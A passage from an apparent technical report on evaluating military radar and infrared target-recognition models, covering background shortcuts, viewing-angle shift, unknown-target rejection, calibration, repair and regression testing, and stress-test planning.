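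A tester could have found the weak video by scoring each video separately, as Alblas and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the surroundings in military images vary too little for the subtraction to work properly. Their approach looks more promising for large collections with many sites, but it would still show only that errors correlate with certain surroundings. Testers would need a control to establish the cause.

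Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) measured how much of an infrared detector's attention fell inside the box around the vehicle in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*. They used SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values that works on small patches of an image. The share was 39% for a detector trained only on real images and 54% after they added simulated ones, and the detector also mistook background for vehicles less often. The drop in these errors makes the attention measurement more believable than a heat map alone. *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes the effect of shortcuts as largely unexplored for small moving targets in infrared video.

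### Shortcuts that a mask cannot isolate

All the masking controls depend on the shortcut and the target being in different parts of the image. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a case where they are not. Its test images show items of clothing pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, with one of three artificial shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that goes with the label, or a colour cast over the whole picture. A mask can remove the square or the background, but the colour cast also covers the clothing, so it remains in any part of the image the tester leaves visible.

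A radar collection could have the same fault if the crew imaged all the tanks on Monday and all the trucks on Tuesday, after the radar had been adjusted. Every pixel of every truck chip would then have slightly different noise. The target-only network would score well and appear to recognise the vehicles. The background-only network would also score well, and the testers might blame the grass. New scenes would expose the fault only if they also broke the link between vehicle type and radar setting. To catch it, the testers would need images of tanks and trucks taken on the same day with the same settings, and they would think to ask for these only if they already suspected the radar.

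## What happens when the viewing angle, the sensor or the set of targets changes?

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described a test of an experimental missile recogniser. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data while reporting about 90% confidence, according to the news site Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

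The case is five years old and is weak evidence about current recognisers. Defense One's account doesn't name the model or the sensors, or give the number of images or the accuracy before the change. It also doesn't specify whether 90% was the program's average confidence or the share of answers it marked as confident. Military Times later wrote that the 25% came from "real conditions", but the original report mentions only a test.

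The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the failure. Researchers have since varied each factor separately using public radar data.

### Accuracy and the angle gap

Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR chips from some of the dataset's four depression angles and tested them on the angles left out. He ran all 14 combinations of one, two or three training angles, with three random seeds each. Every network got 230 chips per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles, so the amount of training data did not depend on the number of angles. The table shows mean accuracy, grouped by the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle.

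| Gap | One training angle | Two | Three | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 37–73% |
| 30° | 39.3% | 36.8% | – | 30–47% |
| 45° | 26.0% | – | – | 22–30% |

Averaged over all the sets, accuracy was 57% with a 15° gap between training and test angles, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out chips from that angle, so the largest drop came in the first 15°. Part of that drop is probably due to leakage, because the held-out chips had near-duplicates in the training data.

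Accuracy at a 15° gap varies widely because some changes in angle are much harder than others. Networks trained at 30° and tested at 45°, or the reverse, scored 71% to 72%, but no network scored above 42% on 60° chips unless its training included some. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest points all change fastest at steep angles, though he didn't test this.

On flat ground, by contrast, the shadow changes less at higher angles. The shadow of a vehicle 2.5 metres high shortens by 5 metres between 15° and 30°, but by only about 1 metre between 45° and 60°. The vehicle's layover grows by 0.8 metres over the first range and 1.8 metres over the second. If geometry explains the trouble at 60°, layover and the bright points are therefore likelier causes than the shadow.

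### Why more training angles did not help

When the number of training chips is fixed, adding an angle leaves fewer chips for the others. A network trained on 230 chips per type at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°. When half of those chips came from 15° instead, the score fell to 63.9%.

Shaya concludes that placing training angles on both sides of the test angle adds little, but his individual results are slightly more encouraging. Training on two angles did better than training on the better one alone in all four cases where the angles lay on opposite sides of the test angle, by 0.3 to 7.1 points. It did worse in all eight cases where both angles lay on the same side, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Twelve cases from one dataset are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the army should first collect training data at the angle its mission will use or, if it can't, at the nearest angle on each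 side.

More training chips from an angle far from the test angle are a poor substitute for chips from a nearer one. Liu and colleagues trained a similar network on every 15° chip in the dataset, about 600 per type.

| Trained at 15°, tested at | 230 chips per type (Shaya) | About 600 chips per type (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| 45° | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 60° | 22.4% | 21.3% |

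The two networks differed in size and training, so this comparison is rough. The extra data seem to have helped at the nearest angle and made no difference at the farthest.

A force still needs to train at more than one angle. The table of gaps covers only angles missing from the training data, and adding an angle greatly improves accuracy at that angle. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network scored 68.6% on 60° chips of vehicle types that had 115 training chips at 15° and 115 at 60°. That was three times the score of a network trained at 15° alone. Training for a drone that may look down at any angle from 15° to 60° requires chips from across that range, and a larger budget to pay for them. The dataset has only 15° steps, so it can't show how closely the angles should be spaced.

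### Other headings and other radars

The viewing angle also includes the vehicle's heading. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on headings from 0° to 60° and tested them on the remaining headings. The best network scored 29.0%. Most did best between 300° and 360°, probably because those views are roughly mirror images of the training views. A training set that shows enemy vehicles only driving towards the sensor would have the same fault.

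Changing the radar's frequency band did much less harm than changing the viewing angle, but the test used closely matched images. When Liu and colleagues trained on X-band chips and tested on the higher-frequency Ku band, the type of network that had scored 63.2% after a 15° change of angle scored 88.4%. It scored 83.1% after a change of polarisation. The chips in the two bands show the same vehicles in the same places, from the same kind of drone and at the same resolution, and a force that buys a different radar will rarely get such a close match. The dataset's tests leave out changes of platform and resolution because of the cost, although *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists coping with different bands and resolutions as a requirement.

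Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) report a harsher test, on ships, in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*. They moved recognisers between images from two satellites, one with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and the other about 20 metres. They trained only a small classifier on top of each of six large pretrained models to sort ships into cargo, tanker and fishing.

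One model, trained on the coarse images and tested on the sharp ones, scored 64.5% by labelling almost every ship as cargo. Cargo ships make up 64.5% of the sharp dataset, so labelling every ship as cargo would have given the same score. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for the three classes, was 33.3%, the same as guessing. When models were trained on the sharp images and tested on the coarse ones, the best balanced accuracy was 45.6%.

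These recognisers were not strong even when the satellite stayed the same, with a best balanced accuracy of 73.4% on the sharp images and 53.2% on the coarse ones. Retraining each model in full might have given better results.

### When only some vehicles lack images

Real reference collections have more gaps for some targets than for others. An army can image its own trucks from every angle, but may have images of a new enemy vehicle from only one. Shaya simulated this with pairs of depression angles. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had 115 training chips at each angle, and the other ten had all 230 at the first angle. He tested at the second angle and rotated the groups so that every type took a turn among the ten with no training chips at that angle.

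| Missing types' training angle → test angle | Missing types, if no type has chips at the test angle | Missing types, if the other 30 have them | The other 30 types | Wrong answers for missing types that name one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 84% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 96% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 98% |

Accuracy on the missing types was lower when the collection held more images of the other types. At the widest gap it fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and in the worst single run to 2.7%. Of the wrong answers, 98% named one of the 30 other types, far more than the 77% expected if they had been spread evenly over the other 39 names.

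The likely reason is that every 60° chip in the training set showed one of those 30 types. A network can lower its loss by learning that anything that looks like a 60° image must be one of them. No mask can isolate this shortcut either, because the vehicle itself looks different at 60°.

The overall score would hide the damage. With the partial collection, average accuracy at 60° over all 40 types is about 54%, compared with 22.4% when no type has 60° chips. A programme manager would see the score more than double while ten vehicle types became almost unrecognisable to the model. A minimum score for each type would reveal this, but only if the test set includes the missing types at that angle. Often it won't, because a team that couldn't get training images of a vehicle probably couldn't get test images either.

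Shaya calls the result a "confident identification" of the wrong vehicle. He measured which names the network gave but not the probabilities it assigned them, so "confident" is a guess.

### Targets that belong to no known class

A vehicle may also be missing from the training collection altogether. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the problem to the traditional assumption that the classes are the same in training and in use. Rejecting image chips whose highest class probability falls below a threshold works only if unknown vehicles tend to get lower probabilities than known ones.

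Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown target gets a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen known one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicles and treated the other five as unknown. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.66 when they swapped the two groups. With the original grouping, reducing the training set from all the available chips to a twentieth of them lowered the same detector's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.53.

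A test with a single group of unknown vehicles can therefore be badly misleading. Even the better MSTAR figures may overstate the detectors' performance, because an unknown vehicle in that dataset is probably surrounded by unfamiliar grass too. An unknown vehicle on familiar ground would probably be harder to reject.

Unknown objects are even harder to reject when they look much like a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studied this problem using photographs that included aircraft types. Classifiers accepted many of the unknown objects with high confidence, and stronger image models could make this worse. The equivalent in the ten-vehicle task would be a recogniser that has learned the T-72 but not the T-62. Testers should include close relatives of the listed vehicles among their unknowns, since an unlisted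 tank is more likely than a shed to be mistaken for a listed one.

Awais and colleagues withheld each of their three ship classes in turn, in both datasets, which made six tests. In three of them, even the best of the six models had an AUROC below 0.5 when its highest class probability served as the signal that a ship was unfamiliar. The model tended to be more confident about the withheld ships than about the ships it had trained on. The distance between an image's features and the average features of the nearest known class was a better signal overall, but its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.88, and it was almost useless for spotting ordinary mistakes among the known classes on familiar data.

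*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports better results for a recogniser that uses radar range profiles (one-dimensional echoes along the line of sight). Under simulated jamming, with three known classes, it reached an AUROC of 0.905. It accepted 99.75% of the known targets. A commander would also need to know how many unknown targets it accepted as known at the same threshold. The AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds.

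A method that classifies known targets more accurately may also be better on average at rejecting unknown ones, but the choice of unknown target can matter more. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that methods with higher accuracy on seven known MSTAR vehicles were also better at rejecting the other three. Awais and colleagues found no such link for ships. When they withheld tankers from the sharp images, classification of the remaining ships was the worst for that dataset, while rejection was the best. The two findings are compatible because the MSTAR paper compared methods on one fixed set of unknowns, while the ship paper varied the unknowns.

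### Calibration and its measurement

Simpson's larger complaint was about the 90%. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, weighted by the number of answers:

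ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. In the invented example below, a recogniser classifies 200 chips at its training angle and 200 at a new one.

| Bin | Familiar angle: chips | Confidence | Accuracy | New angle: chips | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 40 | 60% | 55% | 50 | 60% | 30% |
| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 75% | 70 | 80% | 40% |
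| 90–100% | 100 | 96% | 93% | 80 | 95% | 50% |
| All | 200 | 84% | 80% | 200 | 81% | 41.5% |

At the familiar angle, the ECE is (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.03) / 200, or 0.04. At the new angle, it is (50 × 0.30 + 70 × 0.40 + 80 × 0.45) / 200, or about 0.40. Accuracy has almost halved, but average confidence has dropped by only three percentage points. An analyst who learned at the familiar angle to trust answers with confidence above 90% would now be wrong on half of them.

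In the Air Force case, if the program's average confidence was 90% and its accuracy on the same answers was 25%, its ECE was at least 0.65, because the average of the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the difference between their averages.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. A ten-vehicle recogniser that gave each vehicle name a 10% probability on every image chip would be right about a tenth of the time on a balanced test, yet its ECE would be close to zero. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) shows a network collapsing in nearly this way during training, with chance-level accuracy and a misleadingly small ECE. ECE also depends on how testers bin the predictions, especially when the test set is small. Testers should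 therefore report it alongside accuracy, and separately for each condition in the operating envelope.

### Why a correction made on familiar data may not last

The standard repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. Before converting a network's scores into probabilities, engineers divide them all by one number, T, which they choose using labelled validation chips. Suppose a network gives three vehicle types scores of 4, 2 and 0. These would normally become probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. With T set to 2, they become 67%, 24% and 9%. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

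Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared calibration methods on MSTAR, with training chips at 15° and test chips at 17° or 30°. Temperature scaling was the most reliable of the conventional methods, while two older ones helped little or made calibration worse.

But T can correct only the overconfidence that shows up in the validation chips. In the example above, a T chosen at the familiar angle would be close to 1, since calibration there was already good, and it would leave the error at the new angle almost unchanged. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, also notes that recalibration is difficult without labelled data from the new conditions. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), networks that read handwritten and photographed digits had an ECE after calibration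 of 1.5% on the kinds of image they had trained on and 16.2% on a new kind.

Overhead imagery shows a similar pattern. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared models that map land cover from optical and radar images together, and found that several were consistently overconfident in cloudy areas. The paper's own model stayed close to calibrated there, so overconfidence under cloud isn't inevitable.

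In the widest comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight datasets of photographs and medical images. For single models, the most effective correction was to add a few irrelevant pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the data used for calibration. Averaging several models also helped, but adding irrelevant pictures often worsened the calibration of these averaged models. Improving calibration under new conditions often worsened it under the old ones, so a buyer may have to choose which matters more. None of the datasets contained radar images, so a team using these methods on vehicle chips would have to check them at the angles and with the unlisted vehicles it expects to meet.

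## How are failures repaired, and how is a repair checked?

Recalibration changes a recogniser's confidence scores but not its answers. When the answers are wrong, engineers have to change the training data, the model or the conditions of use, and then check that the change worked.

1. Reproduce the failure. Run the same version of the model on the same chips, with the same image-processing software, and confirm that the errors recur.
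2. Find the cause, using masking controls or new scenes.
3. Choose a remedy for that cause.
4. Retrain with several random seeds and change nothing else.
5. Repeat the diagnostic that exposed the fault.
6. Run regression tests, which check that the new version hasn't become worse at anything else.
7. Test the chosen version on independent data that played no part in the earlier steps.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing describes much the same loop. Programmes may repeat training, verification and validation until the model reaches the required performance, and test plans must identify the regression tests that go with retraining.

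Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, followed the first five steps for a fault that came from the image files. MSTAR is available as raw radar data and as JPEG pictures meant for display. In the JPEGs taken at 30°, the ground around the BRDM-2 is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1. A network trained on JPEGs scored 97.2%, and the researchers suspected it was using this difference. They made new test pictures from the raw data with the contrast evened out, and the same network scored 65.3%. When they evened out the training pictures too, accuracy averaged 88.5% over ten runs.

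The useful comparison is between the two scores on balanced pictures, 65.3% before the repair and 88.5% after. A manager who compared only 97.2% with 88.5% would have rejected the repair. The gain on balanced pictures may slightly overstate the repair's benefit, because the first network had never seen such pictures and their unfamiliar look may have lowered its score.

### New images and edited backgrounds

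If every T-72 stood on one site and every truck on another, the most direct remedy is to image both types on both sites. Both types have to be on each site on the same day, in randomly chosen positions. If the two groups only swapped sites after a week, and it rained in the second week, the first site would be dry in every tank chip and wet in every truck chip, and the second site would be the reverse. A model could still tell the types apart by learning what each site looks like wet and dry.

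Adding scenes without this kind of planning may not help much. Liu and colleagues gave ATRNet-STAR five scenes, compared with one in MSTAR, but a network could still identify 63.3% of its vehicles from the background. New images are expensive, but they can capture real conditions, such as snow, that the first collection lacked.

Swapping backgrounds takes fewer resources. Geng and colleagues took 175 clutter patches from the MSTAR flights, which recorded roads, trees, streams and car parks as well as grass. They split the patches into training and test pools, then placed each vehicle and its shadow on a random patch. Networks trained on the original chips scored between 50% and 60% on the swapped test chips, while networks trained on swapped chips scored above 90%. With two swapped copies of every training chip, accuracy on the swapped test chips roughly matched the original networks' accuracy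 on the original test chips.

Keeping the pools separate prevented the networks from seeing the test backgrounds during training. But both pools came from the same radar programme, so the result is only weak evidence about other radars or very different ground.

Swapping also leaves traces of the old ground in the vehicle's image. Some of the radar's energy bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, so the ground affects the vehicle's bright points. If a tank is cut from an image of grass and pasted onto a car park, it keeps the reflections it had on grass.

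The randomised signal-to-clutter ratio that Li and colleagues used is a milder edit. It keeps the original clutter and changes only its brightness. To move a chip from its measured ratio, SCR, to a randomly drawn one, SCR′, they multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

For a T-62 chip at 13.8 dB and a randomly drawn value of 11.8 dB, α is about 1.26, which makes the ground 26% brighter. Adjusting the ground this way greatly reduced the smallest network's use of clutter but hardly affected the largest network, which could still use texture. The method therefore suits a brightness fault like the one in the JPEGs, and a team that applies it to a large network should repeat the background tests to check that it worked.

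### Removing the background or penalising its use

Engineers can also hide the background. Cropping requires only the vehicle's position, and it raised the accuracy of Shaya's network by eight points on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes. Segmentation removes more of the background by marking the vehicle's pixels and blanking the rest. However, *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) notes that pixel-level masks are rarely available for radar images and are difficult to produce automatically.

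Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, compared segmentation with a penalty for using clutter. For each training chip, they made a variant with the same vehicle and shadow on a blank or randomly noisy background. Training then lowered

loss = ½(L₁ + L₂) + λD

where L₁ and L₂ are the ordinary losses on the original chip and its variant, D measures how much the network's internal features differ between the two, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that responds to grass changes between the two chips and raises D. A feature that responds to the turret stays nearly the same and costs nothing.

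The researchers then tested the networks on vehicles surrounded by real clutter from MSTAR's wider scenes, which they hadn't used in training. In a second test, they made the original clutter about 1.4 times brighter. The results below are for ResNet18, a common image network.

| Training method | Ordinary test | Points lost on other clutter | Points lost with brighter clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
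| Ordinary training | 98.4% | 56.7 | 51.0 |
| Penalty on clutter features | 97.1% | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| Segmentation, accurate masks | 97.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Segmentation, automatic masks | 95.2% | 40.9 | 44.8 |

Accurate masks solve the problem completely because no clutter reaches the network. But those masks come from 3D models of the vehicles, so a user would have to identify the vehicle in the chip before choosing its mask. Most of the fault returned when an automatic method produced the masks.

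The penalty looks more practical because it needs masks only during training. It worked about as well against new clutter on A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar, where it cut the loss from 47.6 points to 0.9. Brighter clutter remained a problem for some networks, and MobileNetV2 still lost 21.5 points. Peng and colleagues also say that a network focused on the target may be easier to fool by interfering with the target.

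Other researchers have tried to separate target from clutter inside the network. *IRASNet* (2024) reports an improvement of about 6% over earlier methods of this kind. Jang and colleagues' method needs no masks for training. On ATRNet-STAR's random split, the regions it found overlapped the reference regions by 36.8% on average, compared with 32.2% for the best earlier method. The regions are still rough, and outlining the target better doesn't guarantee better recognition.

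A higher score on the standard test doesn't show that a repair of this kind worked. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair that adds a second network, which learns to give more weight to useful features and less to the rest. Accuracy on MSTAR's standard test rose from 92.8% to 98.6% for one network. It also rose from 96.4% to 98.4% at a depression angle of 30°, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on T-72s that were absent from the training set.

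These gains are real, but networks can score higher on the standard test by using clutter, and the second network adds capacity that could have improved accuracy in other ways. Dong and colleagues didn't test the repaired networks on swapped backgrounds, so their results can't establish that the networks stopped relying on the ground.

### Synthetic training images

Simulation can produce images of any vehicle on any ground. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained networks entirely on simulated chips and tested them on real MSTAR chips. They used two simulators with the same 3D models from the internet. One searches each model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as plates and corners, and the other traces rays as they bounce. Networks scored 80.6% when trained on chips from the first simulator, 86.4% on chips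 from the second, and 87.9% on chips from both.

During training, the software randomly varied each chip's clutter, noise and resolution, along with the vehicle's position, so the networks could not learn which patch of MSTAR grass went with which vehicle. The best of the three scores is about 11 points below the usual 99%, partly because the simulated vehicles are imperfect, but perhaps also because networks trained on real MSTAR chips use the grass to help identify the vehicles.

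*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* used the ray-tracing simulator to study reflections between the vehicle and the ground, which background swapping can't change.

| Ground in the simulated training chips | Accuracy on real MSTAR chips |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat ground | 79.4% |
| One type of rough ground, worst of nine | 82.3% |
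| One type of rough ground, best of nine | 86.4% |
| All nine types mixed | 86.5% |

The mixture of ground types did as well as the best single type, which a team wouldn't know in advance. In further tests on simulated chips, networks trained on one type of ground lost an average of 3.7 points on the others. The simulator produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. A team could therefore add a missing type of ground in an afternoon, although retraining takes a few hours per network.

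Camus and colleagues report similar results on a second set of real images, with different targets and a different radar. The paper doesn't give the figures, but this is stronger evidence than another MSTAR score because the team that made the simulated chips and trained the networks never saw the test images. The researchers conclude that real images seem more useful for adjusting the simulator and validating the model than for training. A team should use separate images for adjustment and validation, because a simulator adjusted to match the test images would make the test too easy.

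### Does broader pretraining fix the fault?

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it for the task. Li and colleagues found that pretraining ConvNeXt-Tiny on photographs raised its accuracy on the standard MSTAR test from 55% to 98% and reduced its reliance on clutter, but it still relied on clutter more than any of the other seven networks they tested.

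Shaya fine-tuned SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and compared it with ConvNeXt-Small, which had been pretrained on photographs. During SARATR-X's pretraining, the network had to fill in hidden parts of each image.

| Test and input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
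| ATRNet-STAR random split, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR new scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR new scenes, target only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

The whole-chip scores on familiar scenes are almost identical, but SARATR-X did four to six points better with the vehicle removed. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to represent terrain texture well, though he hasn't tested this.

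He concludes that radar pretraining strengthens the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the two networks also differ in design and input size, and he didn't train SARATR-X without pretraining for comparison. The background-only scores measure how much each design can learn from the ground, not how much it uses the ground when the vehicle is visible. On new scenes, hiding the background helped SARATR-X by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt by 8.0, which suggests that the background harmed both similarly.

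The ranking on new scenes isn't settled either. Liu and colleagues got 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for their ConvNeXt. All four scores are far too low for use, so neither kind of pretraining solves the problem of new scenes. Li and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they compared pretraining with no pretraining and tested on familiar scenes.

More radar pretraining might help, but radar images are scarce. *SARATR-X* (2024) reports that its model tended to overfit during long pretraining, and that the noise and low resolution of radar images made this worse. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) instead used ordinary images of vehicles to guide the training of a radar recogniser. Its accuracy on seven civilian vehicle classes was 52.2%, compared with 41.1% for an image model used without further training. The paper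 notes that a stronger test would use different vehicles, places or flights for the ordinary images and the radar training images.

### Checking that nothing else has worsened

A repair can improve a network's performance on some vehicles and worsen it on others. Geng and colleagues trained networks to reject unknown vehicles by showing them 2,491 images of ships and other military targets and rewarding them for assigning each image the same probability of belonging to every known class. After they added 1,146 images of bulldozers and trucks, and with the threshold set to accept 95% of known vehicles, the share of unknown vehicles rejected rose by four percentage points on average, but fell by about eight points when the unknown vehicle was the ZSU-23-4.

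Shaya's partial collections had a similar effect, since adding 60° images of 30 vehicle types made the other ten harder to recognise. A regression test therefore needs separate scores for each vehicle and condition, including those the repair wasn't meant to affect.

It should also compare the old and new versions chip by chip. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 chips right and the new one gets 920. The repair may have fixed 20 errors and caused none, or fixed 120 and caused 100. If the chips are independent, testers can calculate

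z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken)

A z above about 2 would be unlikely if the two versions were equally good. It is 4.5 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so the second improvement could easily be luck. The second repair also introduced 100 new errors, and someone should check whether they include bulldozers misidentified as tanks.

A network that stops using clutter may score slightly lower on the old test, as ResNet18 did, because clutter was a useful cue there. Testers should therefore agree in advance on how large a drop they will accept, rather than forbid any drop. The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that developers refine machine-learning models continually, which requires continual evaluation. The department's manual on operational testing calls for automating regression tests as much as possible, which is fairly easy for a recogniser with a fixed answer key.

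### How repeated tuning spoils a test

Suppose a contract requires 85% on a test of 100 independent chips, and the current model's true accuracy is 80%. Its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four points, so it has a 13% chance of passing. The engineers then try 20 repairs, none of which changes its true accuracy. If the 20 scores are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. The best version will typically score about 87%.

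On 100 new chips, that version would again average 80% and have a 13% chance of passing. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the engineers only have to keep the version with the best score and report that score.

Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same chips, so their scores aren't independent and the inflation is usually smaller. A larger test also reduces the inflation. With 1,000 independent chips, the best of the 20 versions would average about 82%. But chips of the same tank on the same afternoon provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent chips, so a test with thousands of chips may reduce the inflation less than its size suggests.

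Published repairs can have this problem. Peng and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty and the mix of blank and noisy backgrounds after comparing the accuracy of different settings on the test chips and on versions of those chips with swapped clutter. Such tuning can't explain an improvement of more than 40 points, but it could explain a lead of a point or two over a rival method. The labels of MSTAR's test chips have been public for decades. Geng and colleagues repeat a call by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf for a new benchmark whose labels researchers can't see.

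Shaya used each of his test sets once and used separate data to choose among training stages. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers withhold the independent test set and add to it over time. Withholding the set works only if testers also limit what they report to the engineers. If they report that the model failed on T-72s in wet grass, the engineers can fix the fault, but the wet-grass chips have then influenced development. Testers should hand those chips over as development data and collect new ones for the next test.

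If engineers repair a fault by training the model on image chips from the factory where the fault appeared, a high score on other chips from that factory shows only that the model has learned that factory. To find out whether the repair works elsewhere, they need to test it on a second factory.

### Restricting use instead of retraining

When no repair is good enough, or there isn't time for one, the force can narrow the operating envelope, for example by allowing Shaya's network over sandstone and bare soil and forbidding it in towns. This takes almost no work, but an enemy who learns of the restriction can move into a town.

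The force can also have the system report a less specific class. Camus and colleagues' networks misclassified 20.4% of T-72s as T-62s. When the researchers counted both types as "main battle tank", overall accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.1% without retraining.

The model can also abstain and pass difficult chips to an analyst. Abstaining below a set confidence works poorly when confidence is badly calibrated. In the invented calibration example from the previous section, a 90% threshold would raise accuracy at the familiar angle from 80% to 93%, but half of the answers that passed it at the new angle would still be wrong.

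Training a model to reject unknown vehicles helps more in some cases than in others. When Geng and colleagues left the T-72 out of training, their detector rejected only 23% of T-72s at the threshold that accepted 95% of known vehicles. When they left out the M548, one of their two trucks, it rejected 19% of M548s. When they left out both trucks, it rejected nearly all of them, probably because no similar vehicle remained among the known classes.

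Shaya proposes sending a chip to an analyst when the radar's depression angle is far from that of the nearest training images of any candidate vehicle. The software has the radar's angle, so it can calculate this gap without relying on the model's confidence. The rule has to cover every vehicle that might be present, not just the one the model names. With his partial collections, most wrong answers for the missing types named a vehicle that did have training images at that angle, so its gap was zero.

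This rule creates a lot of work for analysts, because every 60° chip has to go to them if even one vehicle that might be in the area lacks 60° images. A force that can rule out that vehicle from other intelligence can accept the model's answer instead.

Once a recogniser is in use, operators rarely learn the correct answers quickly enough to track its accuracy, but software can compare the depression angle, ground brightness and signal-to-clutter ratio of incoming data with those of the training data and alert operators to differences. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift, meaning a change in the incoming data over time. An alert doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, and the software won't alert operators to changes it doesn't measure.

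The manual also requires testers to support ways to disengage a system, return it to an earlier version, or switch it to a safer mode. An earlier version helps if the latest retraining caused the problem. If the enemy has started covering its tanks with nets, the earlier version will probably fail too, and the analyst will have to take over until the engineers have new images.

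## How do test findings feed later stress testing?

A stress test deliberately pushes conditions towards or past the edge of the operating envelope to find where a recogniser's performance breaks down. It can show, for example, how the recogniser copes with camouflage nets before an enemy hides its tanks under them. There is never enough money to test every condition, and the failures already on record are the best guide to where to start.

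The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires test teams to record the issues they find so that these inform later test plans. SERC (2023), a university research centre that the department funds, similarly says in its list of best practices that testers must learn which factors are critical at each level of testing.

### From a failure to a stress factor

A useful failure report names the condition that changed. Seif and colleagues studied a program that detects people and vehicles in drone video. They mapped where in the frame it missed objects or located them wrongly, and most of the errors were near the edges. Position in the frame is therefore a factor that testers can set to the centre, the edge or somewhere between.

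The table does the same for findings from earlier sections. The levels are only suggestions.

| Finding | Factor | Levels to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapsed in towns | Ground | Training site, similar site, town |
| Accuracy fell at new depression angles | Gap to the nearest training angle | 0°, 5°, 10° |
| One video had poor picture quality | Sensor condition | Normal, noisy, partly failed |
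| The dataset left out heavily hidden vehicles | Share of the vehicle hidden | None, a quarter, half |
| The drones never flew in rain or snow | Weather | Dry, rain, snow |
| The enemy has started using nets | Deception | None, net, net and decoys |

Some of these are gaps in the data rather than failures, but a gap is just as good a reason for a test.

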